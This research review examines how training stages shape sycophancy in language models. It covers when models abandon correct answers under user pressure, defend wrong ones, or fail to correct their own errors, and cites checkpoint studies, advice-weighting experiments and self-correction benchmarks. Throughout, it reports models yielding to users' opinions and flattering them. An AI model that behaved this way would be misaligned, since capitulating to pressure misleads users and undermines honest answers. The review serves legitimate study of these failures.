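In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. Each test gave the model a short account of a moral situation, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other. The user then stated the opposite opinion, expressed doubt or made a neutral remark.

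At the end of its first phase of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B had a 46% chance of changing its verdict even when the user made only the neutral remark that they'd been looking at the question again. Huang and Cai therefore count only the additional changes that an objection causes.

By this measure, most lineages yielded to stated opinions before post-training, but they started at different times. K2-Horizon 3.7B did so at its earliest published checkpoint. In Apertus v1 8B, a stated opinion raised the chance of a changed answer by only 10 percentage points in the base model, but by 27 after SFT. In Olmo 3 7B, the effect jumped from 24 to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the phase in which its developers added example instructions. Doubts expressed without an opinion had much weaker effects in this model. Across 29 lineages, the effect typically rose or fell by 11 points between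 the base model and the finished one.

Much of Olmo 3's midtraining data was synthetic, so its base model may have learned to give way from the example instructions in that data rather than from human text. That can't be the whole explanation, because Apertus also had instruction-like text in its pretraining data and changed little until SFT. The method may also exaggerate the effect. A base model has no particular reason to keep a verdict that a researcher wrote, especially if it would have given the opposite one.

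### What preference training adds

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that Olmo 3 7B gave up correct answers much more often after DPO. They used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in their study answered correctly, and objected to the answers in 11 ways, none of which named another answer. Olmo 3 7B gave up 12.5% of its correct answers after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after outcome training.

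On the same test, Tülu 3's capitulation rate fell, unlike Olmo 3's, from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% at the end of training. Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also found that Tülu 3 gave way less after DPO. The effect of preference training on capitulation therefore varies between models. Blank and colleagues attribute most of the rise in Olmo 3 to the choice of models that wrote its preferred and rejected replies.

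Yang and colleagues saw only a small rise in Olmo 3 during DPO, from 60.5% to 63.8%. A further test by Blank and colleagues may explain why. When the user named a particular wrong answer, Olmo 3 switched in 97.5% of cases after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so the rate had almost no room to rise. All the objections used by Yang and colleagues name an answer, so their test is poorly suited to detecting a change in how a model responds to plain doubt. Their argument that preference training plays a secondary role is therefore stronger for objections that name an answer than for "Are you sure?"

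Later training can also make models agree more with users' opinions. In Olmo 3, agreement rose from 82% to 94% during outcome training, a larger increase than SFT or DPO had produced. In Tülu 3, agreement was already 92% after DPO and rose by less than two points during outcome training.

Even a behaviour that appears during SFT may come partly from reward, because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the models that generated much of the SFT data had already had preference training.

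### What carries over from pretraining

A model could inherit a disposition from pretraining even if it rarely acts on it until later. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) looked for such dispositions in 32 checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 and Apertus. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activity on text with the trait and on text without it.

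Sycophancy was one of the traits whose directions formed early and still steered the post-trained model, whereas Huang and Cai found that Olmo 3's tendency to give way jumped only in midtraining. A model may therefore have a usable representation of sycophancy well before it shows much sycophancy in conversation. This is consistent with the view that post-training selects among characters the model has already learned, but it doesn't show that pretraining made the assistant sycophantic, because a model can represent a trait without having it.

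Yang and colleagues used similar directions to score training data. On average, SFT and preference data matched the sycophancy direction about equally well, while pretraining text matched it less. Because SFT also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

The examples make this inference doubtful. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the best-matching data came from collections of mathematics problems about people such as Mr. Johnson, a farmer weighing his cows, which are not obviously sycophantic. The researchers had extracted the direction from questions in which a named user gives a short biography and states an opinion, so it may partly represent text about named people. Adding the direction to Olmo 3 also raised sycophancy in the model's open-ended replies by only 0.8 points on a 100-point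 scale, compared with 26.5 points for SmolLM3.

Another test for inheritance is whether a finished model gives way on the same questions as its base model. For each moral account, Huang and Cai measured how much more likely a model was to change its verdict when the user gave an opposing opinion. They then tested whether an earlier checkpoint's results helped predict the finished model's, beyond what its answers without pressure already predicted. A score of 0 meant no help and 1 meant perfect prediction.

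The typical base model scored 0.03. The SFT checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 scored between 0.39 and 0.89, and checkpoints after DPO scored between 0.78 and 0.97. Even two chat models from the same base can give way on different questions. Hermes 3 and Meta's own chat model started from the same Llama base, but on the peanut account the opposing opinion raised the chance of a change from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model.

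Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips both SFT and DPO. For its five versions, the base model's score was between 0.33 and 0.94, so outcome training by itself left much more of the original pattern in place. A model is therefore more likely to acquire its particular weaknesses during SFT and preference training, although other kinds of outcome training might change more.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), gives pretraining a larger role. In an experiment called cross-tuning, they swapped two sets of SFT data between two base models and trained all four combinations, each with three random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance. Models trained on the same SFT data should resemble each other if a bias came from that data, while models with the same base should do so if it came from pretraining.

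Across more than 30 cognitive biases, models with the same base model had more similar bias patterns than models that shared only their SFT data. Because the researchers controlled which data each model received, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of published checkpoints. The experiment also suggests that human-like biases can survive a change in SFT data, which is consistent with the imitation account.

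The experiment provides limited evidence about persistence in error. The models were small, and the experiment stopped after SFT, so it didn't test the effects of preference or outcome training. It also measured biases in judgment rather than replies to a user who objects.

These limits may explain why the result differs from Huang and Cai's. In their data, most of the pattern in the finished Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models was in place only after DPO, a stage that cross-tuning left out. The two studies also describe behaviour at different levels of detail. Two models could share a general preference, such as for the first option they see, and still give way to objections on different questions. A cross-tuning experiment that used disputes and continued through preference training would better test where persistence comes from.

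### Wrong answers under challenge

Most of this research measures how often models abandon correct answers. Blank and colleagues included only questions that every model got right, and the conversations Yao and colleagues analysed also began with a correct answer. A model may keep a correct answer because it recognises that the user is wrong or because it changes its answers less often in general. Only the second reason would also lead it to keep its errors.

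Yang and colleagues report figures for wrong answers. When a model's first answer was wrong, the researchers' objection named the right one. The rates in the table are simple averages over Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Each is a share of either the exchanges that began with a right answer or those that began with a wrong one.

| | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Finished model |
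|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: right answers dropped | 66% | 37% | 36% | 37% |
| Mathematics: wrong answers corrected | 74% | 43% | 51% | 50% |
| Medicine: right answers dropped | 70% | 84% | 79% | 78% |
| Medicine: wrong answers corrected | 63% | 85% | 81% | 83% |

In mathematics, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made all three models less likely to drop right answers but also less likely to correct wrong ones. The share of errors left uncorrected rose from 26% to 57%. In medicine, SFT made all three more likely to give in, whether their answers were right or wrong. SFT therefore seems to have changed how readily the models revise their answers in each subject, without making them defend errors in particular.

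The rise in defence of errors in mathematics may come partly from the questions. Each checkpoint had its own set of wrong answers, and as a model gets better at arithmetic, its remaining errors will tend to be on harder problems. The model may check the user's answer by reworking the problem, repeat its mistake, and reject the correction because its own answer still appears correct.

The uncorrected answers also include replies in which the model switched to a different wrong answer or went off topic instead of defending its original answer. Half of the objections came before the question, so some of the errors were new answers given despite a correct hint. The figures therefore indicate only roughly how often models persisted.

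Preference training had no consistent effect on these errors. With both subjects combined, the share left uncorrected rose by 3 percentage points in SmolLM3 and 5 in Olmo 3, but fell by more than 8 in Tülu 3. In mathematics, the share of errors that Tülu 3 corrected rose from 43% to 74%, and it abandoned fewer correct answers. The two models that went through outcome training changed by about two points or less at that stage. If these rewards generally taught models to stand by their errors, the uncorrected share should have risen more consistently. The rewards might still have made the models argue more forcefully for the errors they kept.

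Finished models don't always yield more often to true objections than to false ones. In mathematics, Olmo 3 dropped a right answer in 61% of exchanges but corrected a wrong one in only 38%. After midtraining on worked reasoning, SmolLM3 dropped only 8% of its right answers and corrected 50% of its wrong ones. Writing out the steps may have helped it check the user's answer. After SFT, it dropped 37% of its right answers and still corrected 48% of its wrong ones.

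Huang and Cai ran a related test on factual claims, again writing the model's first verdict themselves. They measured how much a finished model's second verdict changed when the user said a claim was false instead of true. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the probability of "false" rose by 84 percentage points when the first verdict was correct and by 76 when it was incorrect. In every finished model they tested, the two shifts were within 16 points of each other. Whether the first verdict was correct made little difference to how far the model followed the user, which again points to a general readiness to revise, although the models were responding to errors they had not made themselves.

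The case that firmness causes persistence is therefore strongest when a claim arrives together with the question. In conversation, post-training also makes many models more willing to comply. When the user named a different answer after the model had replied, OLMo 2 gave up even its firmest correct answers every time, and Llama 3.1 and Mistral's chat models gave up nearly all of theirs. If these models treat their wrong answers the same way, a user who names the right answer should usually get a correction, however firm the wrong answer was. Qwen2.5's chat model gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so firmness could keep it from correcting more of its errors.

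None of these studies counts how often a model defends an error it keeps. Yao and colleagues, like Huang and Cai, measured the probabilities of single letters or words, which can't show whether a model is defending its answer. The models that Yang and colleagues tested could write several hundred words in reply to an objection. Sorting those replies into plain repetitions, defences, concessions and new mistakes would show at which stage models start to defend their errors, and whether they do so more as training continues.

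## Why the same models abandon right answers and defend wrong ones

Many of the chat models in the checkpoint studies gave up correct answers when a user objected. If training had only made models reluctant to admit error, they would have kept those answers, so an explanation of why models defend wrong answers also has to fit the fact that they abandon right ones. Models may have two opposing tendencies, one to defend their answers and one to give in to the user. Or they may have a single readiness to change answers, with different results depending on whether the first answer was right.

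### Hiding a model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) looked for both tendencies in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They first asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They measured its confidence using the probabilities it gave to the answer letters "a" and "b", rescaled to match how often it was right.

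A second prompt repeated the question and let the model change its answer. Half of these prompts included the model's first answer, and the other half had "xx" in its place. A language model remembers only the text it receives, so with "xx" it had no access to its first answer. Researchers can't do this with human participants, who remember what they said.

The second prompt also described an adviser, supposedly another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer replaced by "xx". The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose whether it agreed or disagreed. Each of the 2,000 questions had 36 versions, which combined two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy.

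Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, these rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Gemma never changed a visible answer unless the adviser disagreed.

Chance explains part of this gap. A model that can't see its first answer has to answer from scratch, and the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1, so it sometimes gave a different one at random. The confidence figures don't have this problem. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the answer added no information about the city. When Gemma saw neither its answer nor any advice, its average confidence barely changed.

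A rise in confidence that comes only from seeing one's own answer is called choice-supportive bias. It resembles people's preference for things they have chosen, but Chen and Risen's criticism of the human experiments doesn't apply here. Gemma already favoured the options it went on to choose, but it did so equally when it couldn't see its answer, so this earlier preference can't explain the difference in confidence.

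### Copying, context and authorship

Gemma was rereading the question, not just copying the visible answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking it which of two numbers was even, a task it almost never gets wrong, and sometimes presenting the wrong answer as one it had given. It changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of the answers it had actually given.

Text in the prompt might also outweigh knowledge stored in the model's weights. The researchers therefore invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were there as well as the first answer. Gemma still changed its answer much less often when it could see its first answer (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%).

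In the last test, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias is specific to the model's own answers. But the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which is a reason to give an answer little weight whoever wrote it. A fairer test would state the same accuracy for Gemma and the other model.

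This result seems to conflict with the finding by Khullar and colleagues that telling a model it had written some code made little difference to its ratings. The reason may be that code can contain signs that the model wrote it, while a single letter contains none, so the model has only the label to rely on.

### How much a disagreement should count

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The adviser would disagree with a correct answer 30% of the time and with a wrong one 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

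0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The model's confidence should therefore fall by about 0.17, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as it should under this rule. In the example, confidence would fall by about 0.43, to 0.37, so the model would switch.

When Gemma could see its answer, it gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight. Kumaran and colleagues' estimate allows for the boost in confidence from seeing the answer. In the example, the advice would lower Gemma's confidence by about 0.34 and the boost would raise it by about 0.21, leaving 0.67. This is close to the correct figure only because the errors from the advice and the boost nearly cancel. The example uses averages that hide a lot of variation, so it is only a rough guide to any one answer.

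Advice that agreed with Gemma had almost the right effect, 1.10 times the Bayesian change. The difference between opposing and supporting advice remains in log-odds, which have no upper limit, so it isn't only because confidence has little room to rise above 0.8. In the same example, opposing advice would move the log-odds 2.3 times as far as it should, and supporting advice 1.1 times.

Gemma even deferred to an adviser who was right 50% of the time on two-option questions, which is no better than chance, so a Bayesian would have ignored the advice. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above about 0.77.

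| Model | Changed under opposing advice, first answer hidden | Changed under opposing advice, first answer visible | Weight on opposing advice (1 = correct) | Weight on supporting advice (1 = correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

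The weights in the table are for trials with the first answer hidden. GPT-4o is the clearest example of how the two effects can occur separately. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible, so it had a strong choice-supportive bias. When an adviser disagreed, showing the first answer made hardly any difference.

Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues show that a model can both stick to its answers too much and change them too easily. They did not report results separately for right and wrong first answers, so the experiments don't show that models tend to keep the wrong ones and abandon the right ones.

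### Objections with and without an answer

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated right first answers from wrong ones, and the objection from any alternative answer it contained. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways.

| User's reply | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) |
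|---|---|---|
| Asks again and says not to change without being sure | 5 | 0 |
| Objects without giving an answer | 71 | 12 |
| Gives a wrong answer without objecting | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| Gives the right answer without objecting | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 15 | 65 |

A bare objection cost the model 60% of its right answers and repaired only 15% of its wrong ones, so it produced both halves of the puzzle at once. Supplying the right answer repaired 70% to 80% of the errors. But a supplied wrong answer could also replace most of the right ones, so the model often adopted whatever it was given without recognising which answer was true. (According to Tran, at least 80% of the losses in the last row are scoring errors, not right answers that the model really gave up.)

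Adding an accusation raised the number of repairs only from 57 to 65, and users who objected while giving a wrong answer did less damage than those who just stated one. This is some evidence against the idea that models give way mainly to placate an unhappy user.

All 81 wrong answers persisted after the request to answer again. Tran fixed two by asking again up to the fifth turn, but none by starting a fresh chat or offering the option to abstain. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

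Two details suggest that the model was less stubborn than these results make it look. Tran had it always choose the most probable next token, so it was almost certain to give the same answer when asked the same question in a new chat. When invited to abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions it had answered wrongly, giving up those answers without finding the right ones. It also abstained on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it was only somewhat more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one.

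Tran repeated the main test on larger samples from four small and mid-sized models, with a threshold fixed in advance. Under the planned scoring, no method that withheld the answer repaired as many as 15% of the errors. Tran also gave the models a sentence from a retrieved document, which repaired 67% to 76% of the errors when it contained the answer and 2% to 12% when it didn't.

### When a model has no better answer

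Some apparent persistence may therefore come from not knowing the right answer. Suppose a model changes its answer after 60% of bare objections, whether the answer was right or wrong. It then loses 60% of its right answers. If a quarter of the replacements for wrong answers are correct, it fixes only 15% of its errors. Tran found these rates, so they could have come from a model that is no more likely to keep a wrong answer than a right one. The one-quarter figure is an assumption chosen to fit the rates, but it is plausible for a small model whose best guess was already wrong.

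The same reasoning could apply to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), which tested two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Under pushback, the models dropped about 42% of their right answers to trivia questions but corrected about 13% of their wrong ones. They would produce these figures if they changed their wrong answers just as often as their right ones and about 30% of the replacements for wrong answers were correct.

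Ignorance can explain why a model doesn't find the right answer, but not why it defends a wrong one, since it could retract that answer without offering another. It also can't explain why a model would abandon right answers more often than wrong ones on two-option questions, where changing a wrong answer always corrects it.

If the lack of an alternative matters, models should correct more errors when they can write long enough replies to work one out. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions and the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B dropped 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it dropped 13.6% and corrected 43.2%.

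Whether objections help overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If it corrects a share c of its wrong answers and drops a share k of its right ones, objections raise its accuracy only if its initial accuracy is below

c / (c + k)

For the longer replies, this threshold was 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or about 76%. Qwen3-4B's initial accuracy was 66%, below the threshold, so the objections raised it by 5.7 points. With short replies, the threshold was about 59%, and the model's accuracy fell slightly.

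Lee also looked for a shared cause inside the models. A probe trained only to distinguish corrected errors from uncorrected ones could also predict which right answers a model would drop, but only when replies were short. In Qwen3-4B, a change to the model's internal activity that stopped it from dropping right answers also removed nearly all its corrections when it had to answer without reasoning. Both behaviours seem to depend on the same readiness to change when a model can't finish its reasoning, but not when it can. All of Lee's models were small, and none of the objections suggested a specific answer.

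The wording of a reply can hide whether the model changed its answer. OLMo 2 opened 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 20% of its right answers. It often apologised and then kept the same answer, much as ChatGPT did with tequila.

### Frontier and reasoning models

The pattern of abandoning right answers and defending wrong ones is far from universal in larger models. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), a user expressed doubt about each model's answers to 200 questions. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 right answers (54%) and corrected 6 of its 67 wrong ones (9%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 7% of its right answers and corrected 14% of its wrong ones, while Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 1% and corrected 23%.

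Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, tested newer models in September 2026. They asked questions about computer-generated images, such as whether a stack of blocks would tip over, and then challenged the answers in three ways. Two challenges suggested an answer, which was wrong if the model had been right and right if the model had been wrong. The third only expressed doubt. The table gives averages over the three challenges, minus the changes that occurred when the user only asked for a final answer.

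| Model | Right answers dropped (percentage points) | Wrong answers corrected (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.2 | 15.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 10.8 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.2 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.9 | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.4 | 53.3 |
| Inkling | 72.8 | 58.2 |

Models that kept their right answers also tended to reject corrections, as we would expect if models differed mainly in how readily they change their answers. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned similar shares of their right answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected many more of its errors. So a model's ability to tell good corrections from bad ones also matters.

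Gemini 3.8 Flash looks stubborn in this test, but not in every situation. When simply asked for a final answer, it corrected about 22% of its errors, while Tran's small model corrected none when asked again. On a separate set of open-ended questions, Jawaid and colleagues showed it three identical replies, supposedly from other models, with an answer and a justification. Right replies raised the share of its errors that it corrected by 77 percentage points, while wrong replies raised the share of right answers that it abandoned by only 10 points. The model can apparently use a correction that comes with reasons, though the agreement among the three replies may also have helped.

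The models answered these questions with little or no reasoning beforehand, but reasoning doesn't make models immune to pressure. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up right judgments in 18% of trials when users asserted something false, according to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026). *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) challenged models for eight rounds, and Claude 4.5 often switched back and forth. GPT-5.2 made few such mistakes, despite its collapse in *Certainty robustness*. The two tests may have allowed it different amounts of reasoning. A single test can't establish that a model is stubborn or compliant.

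### Arguments credited to the model itself

A model's tendency to favor its own answers can also make it abandon a correct one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave models an argument for a wrong option after the models had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. In some trials, they also told the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. This made all seven models abandon correct answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The rate rose from 23% to 30% for GPT-5.1 and from 64% to 83% for the small Qwen3.5-4B.

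A drive to agree with its own statements would explain this, since the model now has two conflicting statements attributed to it. But the extra sentence also gives the model a reason to doubt its current answer, just as a person should be less sure of an answer after learning that they once argued for a different one.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) found that newer models are less influenced by who is said to have given an answer. Each model was given moral dilemmas with answers from 1 to 7 and told that a position it didn't favour was an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o preferred that position to its own original one in 91% of cases when the prompt attributed it to GPT-4o, 44% when it attributed it to the user and 17% when it attributed it to another AI. For GPT-5.4, the rates for itself and another AI differed by only 5 percentage points.

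In cases where GPT-4o had adopted the planted position, it still favoured that position after a counterargument about 24% of the time, regardless of whom the prompt had credited with it. Wang and Koch infer that a model adopts a position through one process and keeps it through another. This inference is uncertain because the counterargument test covered only positions the model had already adopted, and the few it adopted from another AI may have been unusually easy for it to accept. The study also used moral dilemmas, which have no correct answer, so it can't show whether a model defends errors more than truths.

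### How each account handles both behaviours

Imitation explains choice-supportive bias fairly well. People show a similar bias, and writers usually agree with what they have just written, so a model that predicts their text should tend to agree with its own. Overreaction to disagreement is harder to explain this way. In experiments on advice, people usually give other people's opinions less weight than their own, whereas Gemma gave opposing advice more than twice its proper weight. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), asking models to state their confidence made them easier to talk out of their answers in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, contrary to what its authors expected from research on people.

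A supporter of imitation could reply that the assistant is a polite character who defers more than most people do. They would then need to show that polite experts, in writing, both become surer of their own answer when they see it and become far too unsure when someone disagrees.

Reward, by contrast, more easily explains why models give in to disagreement than why they stick to their answers. Raters like agreement, so preference training could teach a model to give disagreement too much weight, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest RLHF as a possible cause. They didn't test this, and the advice in their experiments came from another language model rather than a user, so the model would have to generalize what it learned about users to any source of disagreement. It is less clear why reward would make a model more confident in an answer just because the answer is visible, when nobody has objected.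 Raters may prefer assistants that don't contradict themselves, but no one seems to have shown that this preference produces the bias.

On the context account, the visible answer and the adviser's answer both pull the next answer towards them because they are part of the text. A model may also treat its own guess as if an informed person had made it, as in the game with the prize and the frog. The account requires no motive, and it fits Tran's finding that a supplied answer usually matters more than an accusation. But an agreeing adviser also adds an answer to the text, and Gemma gave that advice almost exactly the right weight. The account also has to explain why the first answer's pull vanished when the prompt credited it to another model.

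Two mechanisms fit Kumaran and colleagues' results better than one. A general readiness to change could make a model yield too much or too little, but it couldn't make GPT-4o keep nearly every visible answer when there is no advice and drop most of them when an adviser disagrees. Seeing its own answer makes the model firmer by adding to that answer's lead, and disagreement then pushes against the lead more than it should. The model keeps its answer if the original lead plus the boost is larger than the push.

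Neither mechanism depends directly on whether the answer is true, so together they don't explain why a model would abandon right answers and keep wrong ones. The lack of a better answer can explain the rest. An objection that makes the model drop a right answer always does harm, but one that makes it drop a wrong answer helps only if the model's next choice is correct.

The two mechanisms may also have different origins. Models may favor their own answers because of pretraining and overreact to disagreement because of later training. The checkpoint studies offer some support for the second claim, since simply expressing doubt swayed three base models much less than the chat models trained from them. But other base models already gave way to stated opinions, and nobody seems to have measured choice-supportive bias at different stages of training.

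Kumaran and colleagues' method would suit that purpose because it needs only the probabilities of two letters, which a base model can also provide. Researchers could run it on each public checkpoint of Olmo 3, showing or hiding the first answer and attributing it to the assistant, another model or a person. If the base model already showed the full choice-supportive bias but weighted opposing advice roughly correctly, and the overweighting appeared during SFT or DPO, the two effects would have different origins. If the base model already showed both effects, preference training couldn't have created either.

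## What changing the training data or the reward shows about the cause

Changing the training data or the reward and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes is a more direct test of cause than comparing checkpoints. Most researchers who do this are trying to make models better at correcting themselves, so their experiments are better evidence of what can remove a fault than of where it came from.

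### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it doesn't know the right answer or because it knows the answer but doesn't use it. Ken Tsui built *Self-Correction Bench* to separate these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply. In this example, the model corrects the error when the user makes it, but leaves it uncorrected in its own reply.

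The self-correction blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Tsui tested 14 open models that answered without a reasoning step, including four Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off. On 1,313 school-level mathematics problems, they reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 18.3% when it was in their own reply. These averages give a blind spot (the relative drop in accuracy) of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or about 79%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across this set, a set of trivial questions and a set of harder problems. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

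The two versions differ both in who seems to have made the error and in whether the model is starting a new reply. The model starts one after a user's message, but after "The answer is 3" in its own reply, it has apparently finished, and the most likely continuation may be to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects. This matters for explaining why models defend their errors, because a user who objects also gives the model a new turn, and no user objects in this benchmark.

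In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models the same instruction to check their work in every condition. In one condition, a wrong claim appeared only in the model's earlier reasoning. In the others, they also repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In the most effective of these conditions, explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. A further test on one model suggested that part of the effect arises because repeating a claim draws attention to it.

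Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model named the wrong claim and rejected it. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the earlier error. Some of the apparent inability to correct errors may therefore be a failure to acknowledge them.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy to correct. Tsui took errors that three small models had actually made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of their errors that the models knew enough to catch. Even that bound is uncertain, because a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds no matter who seems to have made the first. The models may not have known how to solve most of the other problems.

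### What the fine-tuning data leave out

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training data. The typical example in common fine-tuning sets contains no correction markers (words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "However" that often introduce a change of mind). The median example contains 30 in one set of worked reasoning written by reasoning models and 170 in another. These counts are only a rough guide, since worked reasoning is much longer than the typical fine-tuning example and "However" often introduces no correction.

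To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 pieces of worked reasoning that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by an average of 76.0%.

| Test | Right after user's error, before and after training | Right after own error, before and after training | Blind spot, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 83% → 9% |
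| School mathematics | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97% → 35% |
| Harder mathematics | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 89% → 21% |

On two of the three tests, the model also became worse at correcting users' errors, which makes the remaining blind spot look smaller. In school mathematics, the blind spot would have been 44% if the model's accuracy after users' errors had stayed at 65.2%. But the model corrected far more errors in its own replies than before. Over 98% of the training examples weren't about mathematics, so it had probably learned a general habit of checking rather than better arithmetic.

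Tsui got an even larger effect without any training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the trivial questions, the models then did slightly better than when the user made the error. The models evidently could correct these errors but rarely started to. People often write "wait" just before they reconsider something, so the models probably learned that pattern in pretraining.

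Tsui also changed two models' internal activity directly, a method called steering. Tsui measured how activity at the end of an error differed between the two versions of the test, then subtracted this difference while the model was processing an error in its own reply. This made its internal state more like the one after a user's error. On school mathematics, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The adjustment also worked on the other two sets of questions for this model. At the strongest setting, the model sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting itself, as if its own words had become a message from the user.

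Steering shows that the model's representation of who is speaking affects whether it corrects an error, though the same representation may also mark the start of a new turn. "Wait" barely changed this representation, so the word must work in some other way.

### Why both sides can claim the blind spot

Tsui thinks fine-tuning data lack corrections because people write and prefer polished answers, and that synthetic data reflect the same preference. On this explanation, the blind spot arises in post-training, but the model learns it from human habits.

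The assistant in the training examples never makes a mistake and then fixes it, so a model trained on them gets plenty of practice at continuing a correct answer and almost none at recovering from a wrong one. This explanation differs from both main accounts of persistence, because the people who wrote the examples weren't defending errors and no one had to reward a model for defending one. The lack of practice could also make the model more prone to the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues described.

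The evidence doesn't establish that fine-tuning created the blind spot. All 14 models had already gone through post-training, and pretraining text also contains few corrections, so the blind spot might already exist in base models. Petrova and Vejsiu attribute it to how errors spread as a model generates text, though their theory has serious problems. Running Tsui's test on base models, with the error placed in either speaker's part of a written dialogue, would show whether the blind spot exists before fine-tuning.

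### Outcome training and the second attempt

Tsui found small blind spots in reasoning models, and in some cases the models corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Reasoning models go through a lot of outcome training, so their blind spots should be large if that training generally taught models to stand by their errors. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 89.4% of the time with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off. Outcome training evidently hadn't made the model unable to correct itself, but the habit of correcting itself hadn't carried over to its replies with reasoning off.

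These corrections all happen within a single reply. In later turns, outcome training can have the opposite effect. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with one attempt at each. They then tested it over five turns, telling it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where it failed all five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

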